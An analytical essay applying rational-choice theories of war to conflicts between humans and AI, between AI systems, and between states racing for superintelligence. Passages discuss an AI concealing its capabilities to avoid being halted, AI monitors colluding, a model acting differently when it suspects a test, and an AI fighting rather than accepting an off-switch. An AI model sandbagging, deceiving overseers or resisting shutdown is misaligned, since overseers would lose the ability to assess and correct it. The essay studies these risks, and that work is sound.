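The first reason is weaker in 2026 than when Goldstein wrote, because evaluators no longer depend on multiple-choice tests. They can give a model long practical tasks, such as writing software or breaking into a test network, and compare its performance with that of skilled people. They can also run the same model thousands of times under different conditions, which no intelligence service could do with Stalin. But a model's chance of winning a war would also depend on how many copies it could run, which machines it controlled and which people helped it, and testing the model doesn't reveal these. The lack of precedents is as much of a problem as before.

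Goldstein recognises that an estimate can be difficult without causing disagreement, since both sides might be equally unsure. He therefore adds three reasons they might disagree. AI systems may analyse evidence differently from people, many people may see AI as a docile tool and take their own victory for granted, and both sides would have reasons to bluff. By Fearon's standard, only bluffing would explain a war between fully rational actors. The other two reasons may well be realistic, but they fit poorly with Goldstein's stated assumption that both sides mostly act rationally.

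An AI system may also have more reason to hide its strength than to exaggerate it. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni 2026) models people who would halt an AI if they knew it was highly capable. Let *V* be the value to the AI of continuing, and η the probability that a test would expose its concealment. Mohseni shows that if highly capable AIs are not too common, and concealment reduces their payoff by less than (1 − η)*V*, they will all hide their abilities in every equilibrium without randomisation. If continuing is worth 10 and tests catch three concealers in ten, an AI would hide its abilities as long as doing so reduced its payoff by less than 7. Like the Russians in 1904, the humans would then be pressing their demands on an opponent stronger than it appeared.

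In this model, even an AI that shares human goals hides its strength if it values continuing to operate, so concealment is not evidence of hostility. That conclusion depends on what else the AI values, since one that strongly valued honesty towards its overseers might not deceive them. Still, Mohseni sensibly recommends that the decision to halt an AI not depend on its capability alone, because such a rule gives every capable system an incentive to fail its tests.

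### Causes of conflict between AI systems

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that general progress in AI may not be enough for AI systems to settle their disputes, because incentives, not a lack of ability, cause the failures to settle. In the example, B makes no error in reasoning when it lies about its costs.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group in London, has tried to list every way in which rational AI systems could end up with an outcome that all of them like less than some alternative. Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, gives six, and argues informally that apart from these there are none:

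1. The systems have private information and can't or won't disclose it.
2. They can't commit themselves to a peaceful settlement.
3. They can't divide the prize or draw lots for it.
4. They settle into a stable pattern of behaviour that is worse for all of them than another stable pattern.
5. They aim for peace but guess wrongly what the others will do.
6. One of them refuses to cooperate because it fears that someone will punish cooperation.

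The first three explanations are Fearon's. Of the others, Clifton takes only one very seriously, which is that rational actors can guess wrongly about each other's strategies because they need not know them. Suppose two AI systems each commit to accepting no less than 60 per cent of a prize before learning what the other has done. Each may have had good reason to expect the other to demand less. Even if they then reveal everything, their commitments are incompatible, and they fight. It might help to have a second commitment ready in case the first ones clash.

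Clifton also considers systems for which conflict isn't a loss. A purely spiteful system would want to minimise what its rival gets, and no deal could satisfy both. Milder spite makes a deal harder to find. If A gains *s* units of satisfaction for every unit B loses, the bargaining range shrinks from *a* + *b* to (*a* + *b*)/(1 + *s*), so the range halves if A values B's losses as much as its own gains. Training could produce a spiteful system by accident, even though nobody would set out to build one. If developers reward whichever system scores highest relative to its opponents, a system can gain as much by harming an opponent as by improving.

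### Inspecting code and weights

A state can't show a rival its leaders' thoughts to prove what they are willing to fight for. An AI system might be able to do something similar by letting a rival read its code or weights, or examine a copy of it. If this worked, B could prove that its cost of war was 0.05, and A would demand only 0.55. If B refused inspection, A could infer that B's cost was 0.25 and demand 0.75, which B would accept. Economists call this unravelling, and in the example it removes all risk of war.

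Inspection can also reveal too much. Clifton's example is a system whose strength depends on a secret weapon, so that proving its strength means revealing how to counter it. Japan faced this problem in 1904. *Conditional Recall* (2025) compares the problem to one Kenneth Arrow described in markets for information, where buyers want to inspect the information before they pay but no longer need to buy it once they have seen it.

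Clifton suggests that two AI systems could send copies of themselves to inspect each other and report only what a bargain requires, such as each side's chance of winning. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) model systems that disclose private information only if certain conditions are met, and prove that, under suitable assumptions, these systems can reach efficient outcomes without a mediator. The conditions must be binding, however, because a system should keep its information secret if its rival can break a promise not to exploit it.

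More theory exists for programs that can read each other and have no other private information. In an open-source game, as *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) defines it, each player submits a program that reads the opponent's source code before it acts. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, study this in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting but both would be better off if both cooperated. Two programs that each defect unless they can prove the other will cooperate end up cooperating. In Duclaux and colleagues' simulations, more transparency also led to more cooperation, even when programs received only partial information about each other. They point out that this is not always good for people, because AI systems meant to monitor one another could cooperate by keeping quiet.

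Real programs are harder to read than the ones in these models. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), a 2013 tournament let programs read their opponents' source code, but analysing the code was so error-prone that the top finishers ignored it. A large model's weights are harder still to interpret. Running a copy of the model in trial conflicts may not show how it would act in a real one, since the copy might behave differently if it suspects a test.

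Clifton gives three further reasons for doubt. Early AI systems might be able to start a destructive conflict before they could understand one another. A system that stopped to make itself more transparent might fall behind its rivals. And in the far future, an AI civilisation's willingness to fight might depend on too many factors for anyone to summarise or verify.

The side that allows inspection may also get a worse settlement. Suppose the higher cost in the earlier example had a probability of 0.3 instead of 0.6. A would then make the safe demand, and a B with a high cost would keep 0.45 of the prize. If A could inspect B and see that its cost was high, A would demand 0.75 and leave B 0.25. An AI system dealing with people would have a particular reason to refuse inspection, because they could examine its weights but it could not examine their brains.

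If a state were run by AI, a rival that inspected the weights of its defence ministry's model might learn what the state would fight for. The rival would still have to find out how many missiles the state had, whether its allies would help, and whether the ministry was really using that model.

### How a state could signal restraint with AI

A state that leads in AI may want to convey restraint instead of resolve. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers a future in which the United States is about to acquire AI powerful enough to overwhelm other countries. Rivals that feared for their survival might attack first. To prevent this, the United States would have to convince them that it would not "trample" them even if it could.

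A private assurance would be cheap talk, so Patell and Guest examine four kinds of costly signal:

| Signal | When the state pays | Can later conduct change the cost? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | A public promise |
| Sunk cost | Now | No | The expense of mobilising troops |
| Installment cost | Later | No | The upkeep of a foreign base |
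| Reducible cost | Now | Yes, it recovers some of the cost if it keeps its word | Assets held by a third party |

Sunk and installment costs fail as signals here for the same reason burning money failed in the earlier example. An aggressive United States would gain more than a restrained one from avoiding an attack, because it would then dominate its rivals. It would therefore spend at least as much to appear harmless. Tying hands works only if the penalty for breaking the promise would exceed the gains from domination, and American voters might not punish a president for deceiving a foreign adversary. A sincere signal could also become outdated, since a new president, or the same one with far more power, might have different aims.

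Patell and Guest think reducible costs are more promising. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely, with the understanding that the host country would seize or destroy them if the United States acted aggressively toward anyone. But the chips would have to be worth more than the gains from aggression, and a country with overwhelming power might be able to take them back.

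The United States could also try to build AI systems that would refuse to help overwhelm another country. Rivals would need to check that the known systems really would refuse, that nobody had altered them since the last inspection, and that no others were hidden in a secret data centre. Patell and Guest think the technology for such checks is at an early stage. Some signals could backfire. New rules for secret AI weapons programmes might reassure a rival about how the United States would use such weapons, but they might also convince it that the weapons were coming soon.

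Signals might not have to be fully convincing, because rivals would also be unsure whether AI could give any country such an advantage. Suppose a rival could certainly remove the threat by attacking first, but would lose a fifth of everything it valued in doing so, and would lose everything if it were trampled. It would attack if it thought the chance of being trampled was above 20 per cent. Measures that lowered its estimate from 30 per cent to 15 would prevent the war, even if it still seriously doubted American intentions.

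## How the inability to commit leads rational actors to war

Two states can fight even if neither has any secrets and both prefer some division of what they dispute to war. The division has to last, and under anarchy nobody can make them keep to it. In a commitment problem, at least one side would later have reason to break such a deal, and the other can see this in advance.

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) argues that scholars had relied too heavily on private information to explain war. If private information were the only cause, states would become less likely to fight as they learned more about each other. But in the 1930s, Britain made concessions while its leaders were unsure how much Hitler wanted, and went to war once they were fairly certain that satisfying him would take more than they could accept. Private information also explains long civil wars poorly, because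 after a few years of fighting each side usually knows the other's abilities well.

### The advantage of striking first

Fearon imagines two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather leave the other alone than face him in a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. In many games, people who expect to meet again cooperate because they can punish a cheat next time, but a gunslinger who has been killed can't retaliate.

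States face the same problem if attacking first greatly improves their chances. Suppose war costs each side 0.1 of the disputed prize, and each would win with probability 0.65 if it struck first and 0.35 if its rival did. Striking first is worth 0.55, so each side needs at least 0.55 of the prize to prefer peace, and no division gives both that much. Yet if both attacked at once, with even odds, each would expect only 0.4, less than the 0.5 it would get from an even split. In general, no division is stable when the gap between an attacker's and a defender's chances of winning is larger than the two sides' combined costs.

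Fearon doubts that the advantage of attacking first has often caused a war by itself. European leaders in July 1914 held extreme views about this advantage, but they had already lived at peace with the same weapons. He thinks it matters more because it leaves less room for agreement. If the gap in the example were 0.15, there would still be a range of stable divisions, but it would be 0.05 wide instead of 0.2, and a small misjudgement about something else could then lead to war.

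Some offensive weapons might have the opposite effect. If a weapon makes both total victory and total defeat more likely, without favouring whoever attacks first, a state that cares mainly about survival has more reason to settle.

### Rising and declining states

Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. The declining state would win a war now with probability 0.7, but its chance will fall to 0.2 in the next period. War costs it 0.1, and the winner keeps the prize in both periods. For the declining state, war now is worth

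0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3

In the first period, the rising state can give up at most the whole prize, which is worth 1. In the second period, it will be strong enough to leave the declining state only what that state could get by fighting, or 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.1 to the declining state, so it attacks.

A split of 70 to 30 in both periods would be better than war for both states. The declining state would get 1.4 instead of 1.3, and the rising state, if it would also lose 0.1 by fighting, would get 0.6 instead of 0.5. But in the second period the rising state could get 0.7 by fighting, so it would not accept 0.3, and the declining state knows this. If the declining state's chance of winning later were 0.5 instead of 0.2, peace could be worth 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 to it, and a deal would be possible.

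The example assumes that the rising state makes the final demand. If the declining state made that demand instead, it could get 0.3 in the second period, and peace would be worth exactly as much to it as war. If the declining state's later chance of winning were only 0.1, it would fight regardless of which state made the final demand.

The speed of the change matters as well as its size. Suppose the prize lasts three periods and the declining state's chance of winning falls from 0.7 to 0.5. Fighting immediately is worth 3 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 2.0. If the chance falls all the way to 0.5 after the first period, peace is worth at most 1 + 2 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 1.9, so the state fights. If it falls to 0.6 in the second period and 0.5 in the third, peace is worth up to 1 + 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 2.1, which is more than war. The slower decline lets the rising state spread its concessions over several periods.

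A preventive war is fought to stop a rival from becoming stronger. In Fearon's model, the declining state attacks because it expects to have to accept a bad peace later, not because it expects its rival to attack. One of his examples is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Iraq would not have gone on to invade the United States, but control of so much oil would have given it great leverage over the American economy.

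In 1914 German and Austrian leaders feared what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans. Russia might have liked to promise restraint to avoid an attack, but once stronger, it would have had every reason to push further, and Austria would have had to accept it. Fearon doesn't think this problem caused the First World War by itself, because German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. But it did make them more willing to risk war.

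A rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving away part of its new strength. In the old European practice of "compensation", a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too. Fearon suggests that states may have done this to avoid a preventive war rather than out of generosity.

### Concessions that strengthen the other side

In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. Finnish leaders feared that he would use the islands to press for more, and he had no way to assure them that he wouldn't. They refused, and the Winter War followed. Finland's wish to look hard to subdue may also have contributed.

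Territory like this is hard to bargain over because the state that gains it also becomes more powerful. The Golan Heights, which Israel captured from Syria in 1967, are another example, since guns on the heights can fire on the land below.

Still, Powell reports that Fearon later found that rational states will not fight over such territory if they can transfer it in small slices, each of which changes the odds of victory only slightly. No single slice is worth a war to the state giving up territory. War remains a danger when one piece of territory, such as a mountain pass or a river crossing, changes the odds a great deal at once.

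### Powell's general condition

Powell shows that all three problems come from large, rapid shifts in power. A state that decides not to strike first gives its rival the chance to do so, which shifts power towards the rival just as economic growth or the loss of a mountain pass would. Let *R* be what the rising side can secure by fighting and *D* what the declining side can secure. If the future counts as much as the present, the two sides are certain to fight when

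R(next period) − R(now) > total − [R(now) + D(now)]

The left side is the growth in the rising actor's power. The right side is the bargaining surplus, the value that the two actors would save by not fighting. In the two-period example with a later chance of 0.1, the rising actor could secure 0.5 by fighting now and 0.8 by fighting later, so its power grows by 0.3. This exceeds the surplus of 2 − 1.8 = 0.2, so war follows.

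If states are very patient and war destroys a share *d* of the prize, the critical shift is *d*/(1 − *d*), or 25 percentage points when war destroys a fifth of the prize. The same threshold applies whether the shift is a fall in one side's chances between periods, the gap between attacking and defending, or the jump from gaining a piece of territory. In Goldstein's model, a disagreement of this size about the odds also rules out a deal. Smaller shifts can still lead to war if the rising side can dictate the later terms, as the two-period example showed.

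Powell treats indivisible prizes as commitment problems too. Two states that can't divide a holy city could draw lots for it, with the same odds each would have in a war, and avoid the damage of fighting. But the loser of the draw might then fight anyway.

Commitment problems can also arise inside a state. Suppose a government has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war that would destroy a tenth of the disputed territory's value. A unified state would settle for anything above 63 per cent of the territory, and its rival would concede up to 73 per cent. But the government is one of two factions, and whichever is in office keeps 80 per cent of what the state has. The government has an even chance of staying in office under peace and a 90 per cent chance if it wins a war. It would need about 93 per cent of the territory to prefer peace, which is more than its rival would concede, so it fights.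 The opposition would gain by promising to share more generously after taking office, but nothing would force it to keep the promise. Two unified states would have settled, so a theorist who assumed unity would misidentify the cause of this war.

Even a stable balance of power can lead to war if it is expensive enough to maintain. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. In Powell's model, at least one of two very patient states prefers war if fighting would destroy a smaller share of their resources than they spend on deterring each other. For example, if together they spend 30 per cent of their resources on deterrence every year, one of them could prefer a war that permanently destroyed 20 per cent.

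### AI as the rising side

In Goldstein's account of war between humanity and AI, humanity is the declining side. He expects AI systems to gain power quickly for several reasons. Models improve predictably as developers train them with more data and computing power. Larger models sometimes suddenly show abilities that smaller versions showed little sign of. AI systems can also help build better AI systems, which can then help even more.

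Goldstein cites the political scientist Jack Levy's examples of sudden shifts of power that proved dangerous. One is Russia's completion of the trans-Siberian railway in 1904, which would have let it move troops to the Far East more quickly. This gave Japan a reason to fight sooner, in addition to the secrets that made the two sides disagree about their odds of winning.

Powell's condition, however, requires a jump in the chance of winning a war. Some sudden gains on tests partly reflect all-or-nothing scoring, in which a model gets no credit until its whole answer is right. A model that became much better at planning overnight would still need factories, weapons and electricity. Self-improvement is the strongest of Goldstein's reasons, because AI systems already do much of the work of building their successors. But it too would take time to change the military balance, unless the systems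 could fight mainly with existing computers.

It is also unclear which AI would be rising. If each new model has different goals from the last, today's systems will lose power to their successors, just as people will. Such a system resembles the declining state in the example, and might act early because its successors would not pursue its aims. If all the models share a goal, the present ones can wait. Goldstein's treatment of AI as a single rising side therefore depends on successive models sharing a goal, which developers may not bring about, even by accident.

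Goldstein thinks people and AI systems would have particular trouble bargaining over a right to self-improvement. People would want to block it because it shifts power, and he sees no obvious compromise, since even a little improvement shifts power a little. But Fearon's result about territory suggests one. If each permitted improvement changed the odds of winning a war only slightly, the two sides might agree on a slow schedule, with people getting something in return at each step. Both sides would need to be able to tell in advance how much an improvement would shift power.

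An off-switch is harder to divide. Suppose an AI actor has an even chance of winning a war now and will have none once people can switch it off. The prize is worth 1 in each of ten periods, and fighting would reduce the AI's payoff by 0.1, so war now is worth 10 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 4.9 to it. People could offer it the whole prize in the first period, worth 1, but could not credibly promise it anything after that. The AI would therefore fight unless it had other reasons to trust people or its own goals favoured accepting the switch. A switch that only paused the system, or that worked only if several independent parties agreed, would shift less power and might be easier to accept, but it would also protect people less.

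### Limits that both sides recognise

Goldstein also asks what would keep a war between people and AI limited. In his example, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side limits itself, that side gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side does best by matching the other, and it should fight a limited war only if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same.

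The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies often limit a war by using focal points, conspicuous stopping places that each expects the other to notice. A river, a coastline, or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons can serve as one. Many of these limits rest on symmetry. A government may spare enemy cities partly so that its enemy will spare its own. This symmetry may be missing between humans and AI systems, since AI systems may have no cities, civilians or territory. Their data centres may also stand inside human cities, where people could hardly attack them without killing other people.

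Goldstein calls this a commitment problem, but by Fearon's definition it is a coordination problem, because each side would want to respect the limit if it expected the other to do the same. Fearon thinks a small number of states should be able to solve such problems by talking. AI systems trained on human writing would also know what a border is and why people fear nuclear weapons, but they might have nothing comparable to lose. That would change the payoffs, so knowing where the limit was would not be enough to make an AI stop there.

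### Goldstein's remedies

Goldstein proposes capping the growth of AI capabilities and limiting the use of AI to improve AI. In Powell's terms, this is the most direct remedy because it slows the shift in power that causes the commitment problem. But a cap is also a promise, and competing companies and states would each gain by breaking it, so someone would have to enforce it before it could reassure anyone about AI.

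Other proposals would create the missing symmetry. Developers could separate civilian from military AI systems, or give AI systems bodies. Governments could give them a territory, such as Antarctica, so that both sides had a border to respect. They could also publish "price lists" that matched each human city with a cluster of computers, an idea that Goldstein adapts from the physicist Leo Szilard. Giving AI systems a territory might limit a war but also make one more likely, because a territory with its own data centres and power stations would be a source of strength, like the Finnish islands but on a much larger scale.

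Goldstein also suggests trading with AI systems and giving them property rights and a share in democratic government, so that they would have more to lose from a war. These measures could help if the systems gained power gradually and depended on people for much of what they wanted. Voting rights would need special rules, because a system that could copy itself a million times before an election could outvote the people of a small country.

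Some of his remedies also conflict. He suggests building AI systems on varied designs to make it harder for them to act together, but systems that can't act together can't make or keep a peace agreement either. People would have to decide whether avoiding a united opponent mattered more to them than having someone to negotiate with.

### States racing for superintelligence

The same problem could arise between states. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) examine the case for the United States racing to build superintelligence, AI that vastly outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks. This case assumes that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. Katzke and Futerman accept these assumptions for the sake of argument and conclude that racing would be extremely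 dangerous.

If the United States were about to gain such an advantage, China or Russia would have a reason to attack its data centres and chip factories first. Patell and Guest's signals of restraint are meant to reduce this danger. A treaty would not remove it, because a state that could overpower everyone else could ignore its treaties. This is the two-period example with the declining side's later chance reduced to nearly zero.

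Katzke and Futerman see only three ways the United States could race without a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not understand what was at stake, but then the United States would have no reason to race. It might keep its progress secret, though such a large project would be hard to hide. Or its rivals might think they could win, which would mean a close race with little time for safety. Katzke and Futerman add that the winner might lose control of what it built, or that whoever controlled it might overthrow democracy at home.

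They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint if it expects restraint from the other, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would race whatever the other did. In their numerical example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and a mutual race is worth 1. Their table seems to swap the two sides' payoffs when only one races, because as printed it would always make restraint the best choice. If the lone racer instead gets 2 and the other side 0, a state should hold back whenever it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too, so inspections would not need to be nearly perfect.

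But the result depends on those payoffs. If a lone racer expected to get 12, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Governments that were confident of controlling superintelligence might see it that way. Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a case in which the United States puts the risk of losing control at 10 per cent, but thinks China is 20 per cent likely to build superintelligence if America does not. With those estimates, a state that cared only about its own survival would build it.

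Katzke and Futerman concede that no realistic promise could change the payoffs when survival is at stake, so they rely on verification instead. Arms control often fails because inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance also reveal military secrets. They think superintelligence would be an easier case, since it would require enormous data centres that satellites can see and that states could keep separate from their military computers. They acknowledge that this would change if developers learned to train such systems with less computing power or to spread the work over many sites. Inspectors would also have to detect cheating early enough for other states to respond. If a state could win within a month of being caught cheating, even perfect detection might only lead other states to start the preventive war.

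### Whether nuclear weapons would prevent the shift

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon doubts that advanced AI would let any state conquer a nuclear-armed rival. The attacker would have to destroy all the rival's nuclear weapons at once or stop every one of them from arriving. A defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities. The attacker could never rehearse the whole operation, so it could not be confident of success. North Korea is far poorer and weaker than the United States, but its few nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade.

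If Fearon is right, the chance of conquest never rises sharply enough to justify a preventive attack on a nuclear-armed state's AI project. New weapons also take time to build and armies take time to learn to use them, which would slow any shift in power. His argument is less reassuring for the great majority of states, which have no nuclear weapons, though most of them could not stop an American or Chinese project anyway.

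In the same collection, Karl Mueller emphasises that leaders act on what they believe. A government might attack because it wrongly expected its nuclear weapons to become useless, and the leading state would struggle to prove it wrong without revealing what its AI could do. This mistaken fear combines a commitment problem with a lack of information.

The two problems can also call for opposite policies. Sarah Kreps, another contributor, argues that a faster and more transparent race might be safer because states would spend less time guessing about one another's progress. That could reduce misjudgement, but greater speed could make the commitment problem worse because, as the three-period example showed, a faster shift in power is harder to compensate for.

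### Promises that AI could make credible

AI might also help to solve commitment problems. Programs that can read each other's code can make their cooperation depend on that code. In the two-period example, the rising side could run a program that took only 30 per cent of the prize in each period, however strong that side became. If its rival could confirm that the program would act this way and that nobody could change it, the 70–30 split would hold.

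That last condition is essential because if an AI-run state's citizens could retrain its AI, the state could still break its promise. If they couldn't, the promise would be more credible, but they would have no remedy if the AI proved harmful or the treaty disastrous. Being able to correct an AI system therefore conflicts with being able to make binding promises through it, at least when the promise covers many years. States could reduce the conflict by requiring both parties to consent to any change, which would protect the promise but still let them fix a fault that both recognised.

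Rival states could go further and jointly train an AI system to enforce their agreement, giving it control of some of their weapons so that it could punish whoever broke the terms. It could also examine each side's secrets and report only whether the terms had been kept. States have occasionally put an authority above themselves, as the American states did when they formed a federal government. None has done so with its most powerful enemies, partly because no such authority could prove it would remain impartial.

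An AI enforcer might not be able to prove its commitment either, since its weights would be as hard to interpret as any other model's. One side's engineers could hide a flaw in the shared system, and any tool for detecting the flaw would need checking too. The states would not need certainty, since an imperfect enforcer could still be better than a likely war. But they would have to agree before either became strong enough not to need the other's cooperation. They would also have to hand over their weapons in small steps, since a state that disarmed all at once would be defenseless against one that delayed.

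A successful agreement could still be bad for everyone outside it. The leaders of two great powers might use a shared enforcer to secure their own rule permanently, and an unbreakable settlement would be impossible to reform.

### Committing too early

Binding commitments can cause conflicts as well as prevent them. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) considers two AI systems that can make fully credible commitments and have no private information in Fearon's sense. Before they bargain, each can restrict the program that will bargain for it. As in Clifton's example, they may commit to incompatible demands and fight.

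A system can have a good reason to commit early. Suppose two systems would split a prize evenly if neither committed to a demand, but if only one committed to demanding 70 per cent, it would get that share. If both committed, they would fight, and each would end up with 20 per cent. A system does better on average by committing if the chance that the other will commit is below two-thirds. Two systems that each put that chance at 50 per cent would therefore both commit, and each would end up with less than if it alone had held back.

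A system might refuse to look at its rival's commitments so that the rival would gain nothing by committing first. DiGiovanni calls this risky because the rival might do the same, and then neither would learn of the other's demand in time to avoid a clash.

Conditional commitments might help. A system could delay its choice of a final program while immediately ruling out some unfair demands, or it could add a clause that reopened the bargaining if the two sides' demands clashed. That clause would need careful terms. If it reduced demands for 50 and 70 per cent equally, to 40 and 60, a system that expected this would have a reason to demand even more at the start.

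## Domestic audiences, and states that might govern without them

A negotiator has to satisfy both a foreign government and the people at home who could block the deal. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, called this a two-level game. A leader sits at one table with foreign leaders and at another with legislators, ministries and interest groups, and a move that helps at one table may hurt at the other. The simplest models of bargaining leave out the domestic table and treat each state as a single party that compares a deal with a war.

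### Deals that both sides can ratify

At the 1978 economic summit in Bonn, West Germany promised to stimulate its economy, Japan promised to aim for faster growth, and President Jimmy Carter promised to free American oil prices from government control. They kept nearly all of these promises. Putnam found that a powerful minority in each government already wanted the policy that foreigners were asking for, but could not get it adopted without foreign pressure, so the deal was not simply three states trading concessions. The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, privately favoured the stimulus and let the other leaders push him into it. Putnam concluded that if "the state" means its central decision-makers, we should treat it as a plural noun.

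Putnam uses the term "win-set" for the set of deals that a negotiator's own side would approve. Approval can depend on groups other than voters or legislators. In 1930 the Japanese military had a special role in ratifying a naval treaty, and a labour union can defeat an agreement with foreign lenders by refusing to cooperate with it.

Suppose states X and Y are dividing fishing waters worth 1. X's side will ratify any deal that gives X at least 0.3, and Y's side will ratify any deal that gives X at most 0.8. If the negotiators settle in the middle, X gets 0.55. Now suppose Y's constitution requires a larger majority, so Y's side will ratify only deals that give X at most 0.5. The middle falls to 0.4, so Y gains from the stricter requirement. But if Y required unanimity, and its most stubborn legislator would give X no more than 0.2, there would be no deal both sides could ratify.

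Y would usually have to choose its rules without knowing X's minimum. Suppose the minimum is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.6, that the negotiators discover it and settle in the middle, and that Y gets nothing if the talks fail.

| Most that Y's side will give X | Chance of a deal | Y's average share when there is a deal | Y's average share overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 100% | 0.45 | 0.45 |
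| 0.5 | 83% | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| 0.2 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.28 |

Some constraint at home helps a state in negotiations, but too much hurts it. In the Panama Canal talks, American negotiators used theirs as leverage, and the Secretary of State repeatedly warned the Panamanians that 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. Before the Falklands War, Britain and Argentina reached several tentative agreements that one side or the other then rejected for domestic reasons. Putnam thinks war became almost inevitable once it was clear that the two countries' win-sets, the agreements each could get accepted at home, did not overlap.

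A leader may also sincerely promise something and then fail to get it approved, which Putnam calls involuntary defection. For example, the Japanese prime minister Eisaku Sato could not keep a promise about textiles that he had made to President Nixon. The leader still wants to keep the promise, unlike in a commitment problem. Outsiders may not be able to tell the two cases apart, and a leader who has changed his mind has good reason to blame his parliament.

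Division at home doesn't always make agreement harder. In one of Putnam's examples, 45 per cent of a country's ratifiers would accept only deal A, 45 per cent would accept only deal B, and 10 per cent would accept either. Each deal can then win 55 per cent of the votes. If 90 per cent would accept only A, the country is more united, but its negotiator has only one deal to offer.

Putnam described the two-level game as a metaphor and admitted that a testable version would need a theory of who has power at home. His basic model also keeps a unitary actor, a single chief negotiator whose only preference is to get a deal approved.

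### How a leader can use an audience

The people at home can also help a leader make a threat. Audience costs are the penalties a leader suffers at home for making a threat and then backing down. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models a crisis as a contest in which each leader can attack, back down or escalate at any moment, and the penalty for backing down grows as the public confrontation continues.

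Suppose a leader values conceding a disputed island at 0 and fighting for it at −0.2. She would concede, and a rival who knows this will ignore her warnings. Now suppose she publicly threatens war, and the penalty she would face at home for backing down lowers the value of conceding to −0.3. She now prefers to fight, so her threat is credible.

A threat can also reveal what a leader already wanted. A second leader values fighting at −0.5 and backing down after a threat at −0.3, so he would still back down. If the island is worth 1 to him, he gains by bluffing only if his rival is more than 23 per cent likely to give way. Leaders who would carry out their threats can accept worse odds. As the crisis continues and leaders stand to lose more by retreating, more of the bluffers should drop out, and each side learns more about the other.

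But two leaders can trap each other into war by making threats. If both value war at −0.2 and backing down from a threat at −0.3, they will fight, even though either would have conceded to avoid war before making the threat.

Fearon inferred that governments with strong domestic audiences, especially democracies, should be more likely to prevail in crises. This is awkward for the unitary model of the state. A ruler who answers to nobody is the closest thing in politics to a single rational actor, but on Fearon's account he would find it harder to convince others that he was not bluffing.

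### Whether audiences punish empty threats

Historical evidence about audience costs is hard to interpret. Leaders who expect severe punishment for an empty threat will rarely make one, so we will rarely see the punishment. *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) avoided this problem with experiments inside opinion surveys. Some Americans read about a president who stayed out of a foreign crisis, and others read about one who threatened force and then did nothing. The second president was less popular under a wide range of conditions. The penalty rose with the level of escalation and was especially clear among politically active citizens. Preliminary evidence suggested that people were worried about the reputation of their country or its leader.

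A leader may still back down when retreat is unpopular, because war may be even more unpopular. In *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, Trager pointed out that Tomz had not compared the two, and used two large survey experiments to measure a president's approval after every outcome of a crisis, including war. In the example above, the penalty of 0.3 makes the threat credible only because it is larger than the loss of 0.2 from fighting. With a penalty of 0.1, the leader would rather retreat than fight, so the threat would not be credible.

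Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. They gave four reasons:

1. Leaders want to stay flexible, so they seldom make threats that clearly bind them.
2. The public cares more about whether a policy is good than about whether it matches what the leader said.
3. People who care about national honour may punish a leader for giving way whether or not there was a threat.
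4. Authoritarian governments on the receiving end don't understand the mechanism in the way the theory requires.

Vague threats are a particularly serious problem for the theory of audience costs, because they let leaders back down without breaking their word. A government that warns of "grave consequences" can later say it meant a boycott. President Eisenhower's administration promised to answer aggression at places and with means of its own choosing, which left it free to do very little. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that opposed a war punished its leader for failing to carry out a threat to start one. Where they did find audience costs, the public had usually wanted a hard line from the start, so it is hard to tell whether it punished leaders for breaking their word or for being too soft.

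Kennedy's televised speech about the missiles in Cuba is one of Fearon's own examples. Announcing the blockade in public made it politically harder for Kennedy to retreat, which by Fearon's reasoning should have impressed Khrushchev. But the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who examined about a dozen crises between great powers, found that Khrushchev had not taken American domestic politics seriously into account.

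Defenders of the theory can reply that the historical record will understate audience costs, for the same reason that led Tomz to use experiments. That reply may support the claim that the public dislikes empty threats, but it doesn't support the claim that leaders often settle crises by binding themselves in public, because if they nearly always leave themselves a way out, they rarely do this.

The claim that democracies have an advantage has also held up poorly. In 2012 Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser found that the standard datasets used to support it contained few cases in which one state had really threatened another to extract a concession. When they looked at a set of actual threats, those from democracies worked no better than others.

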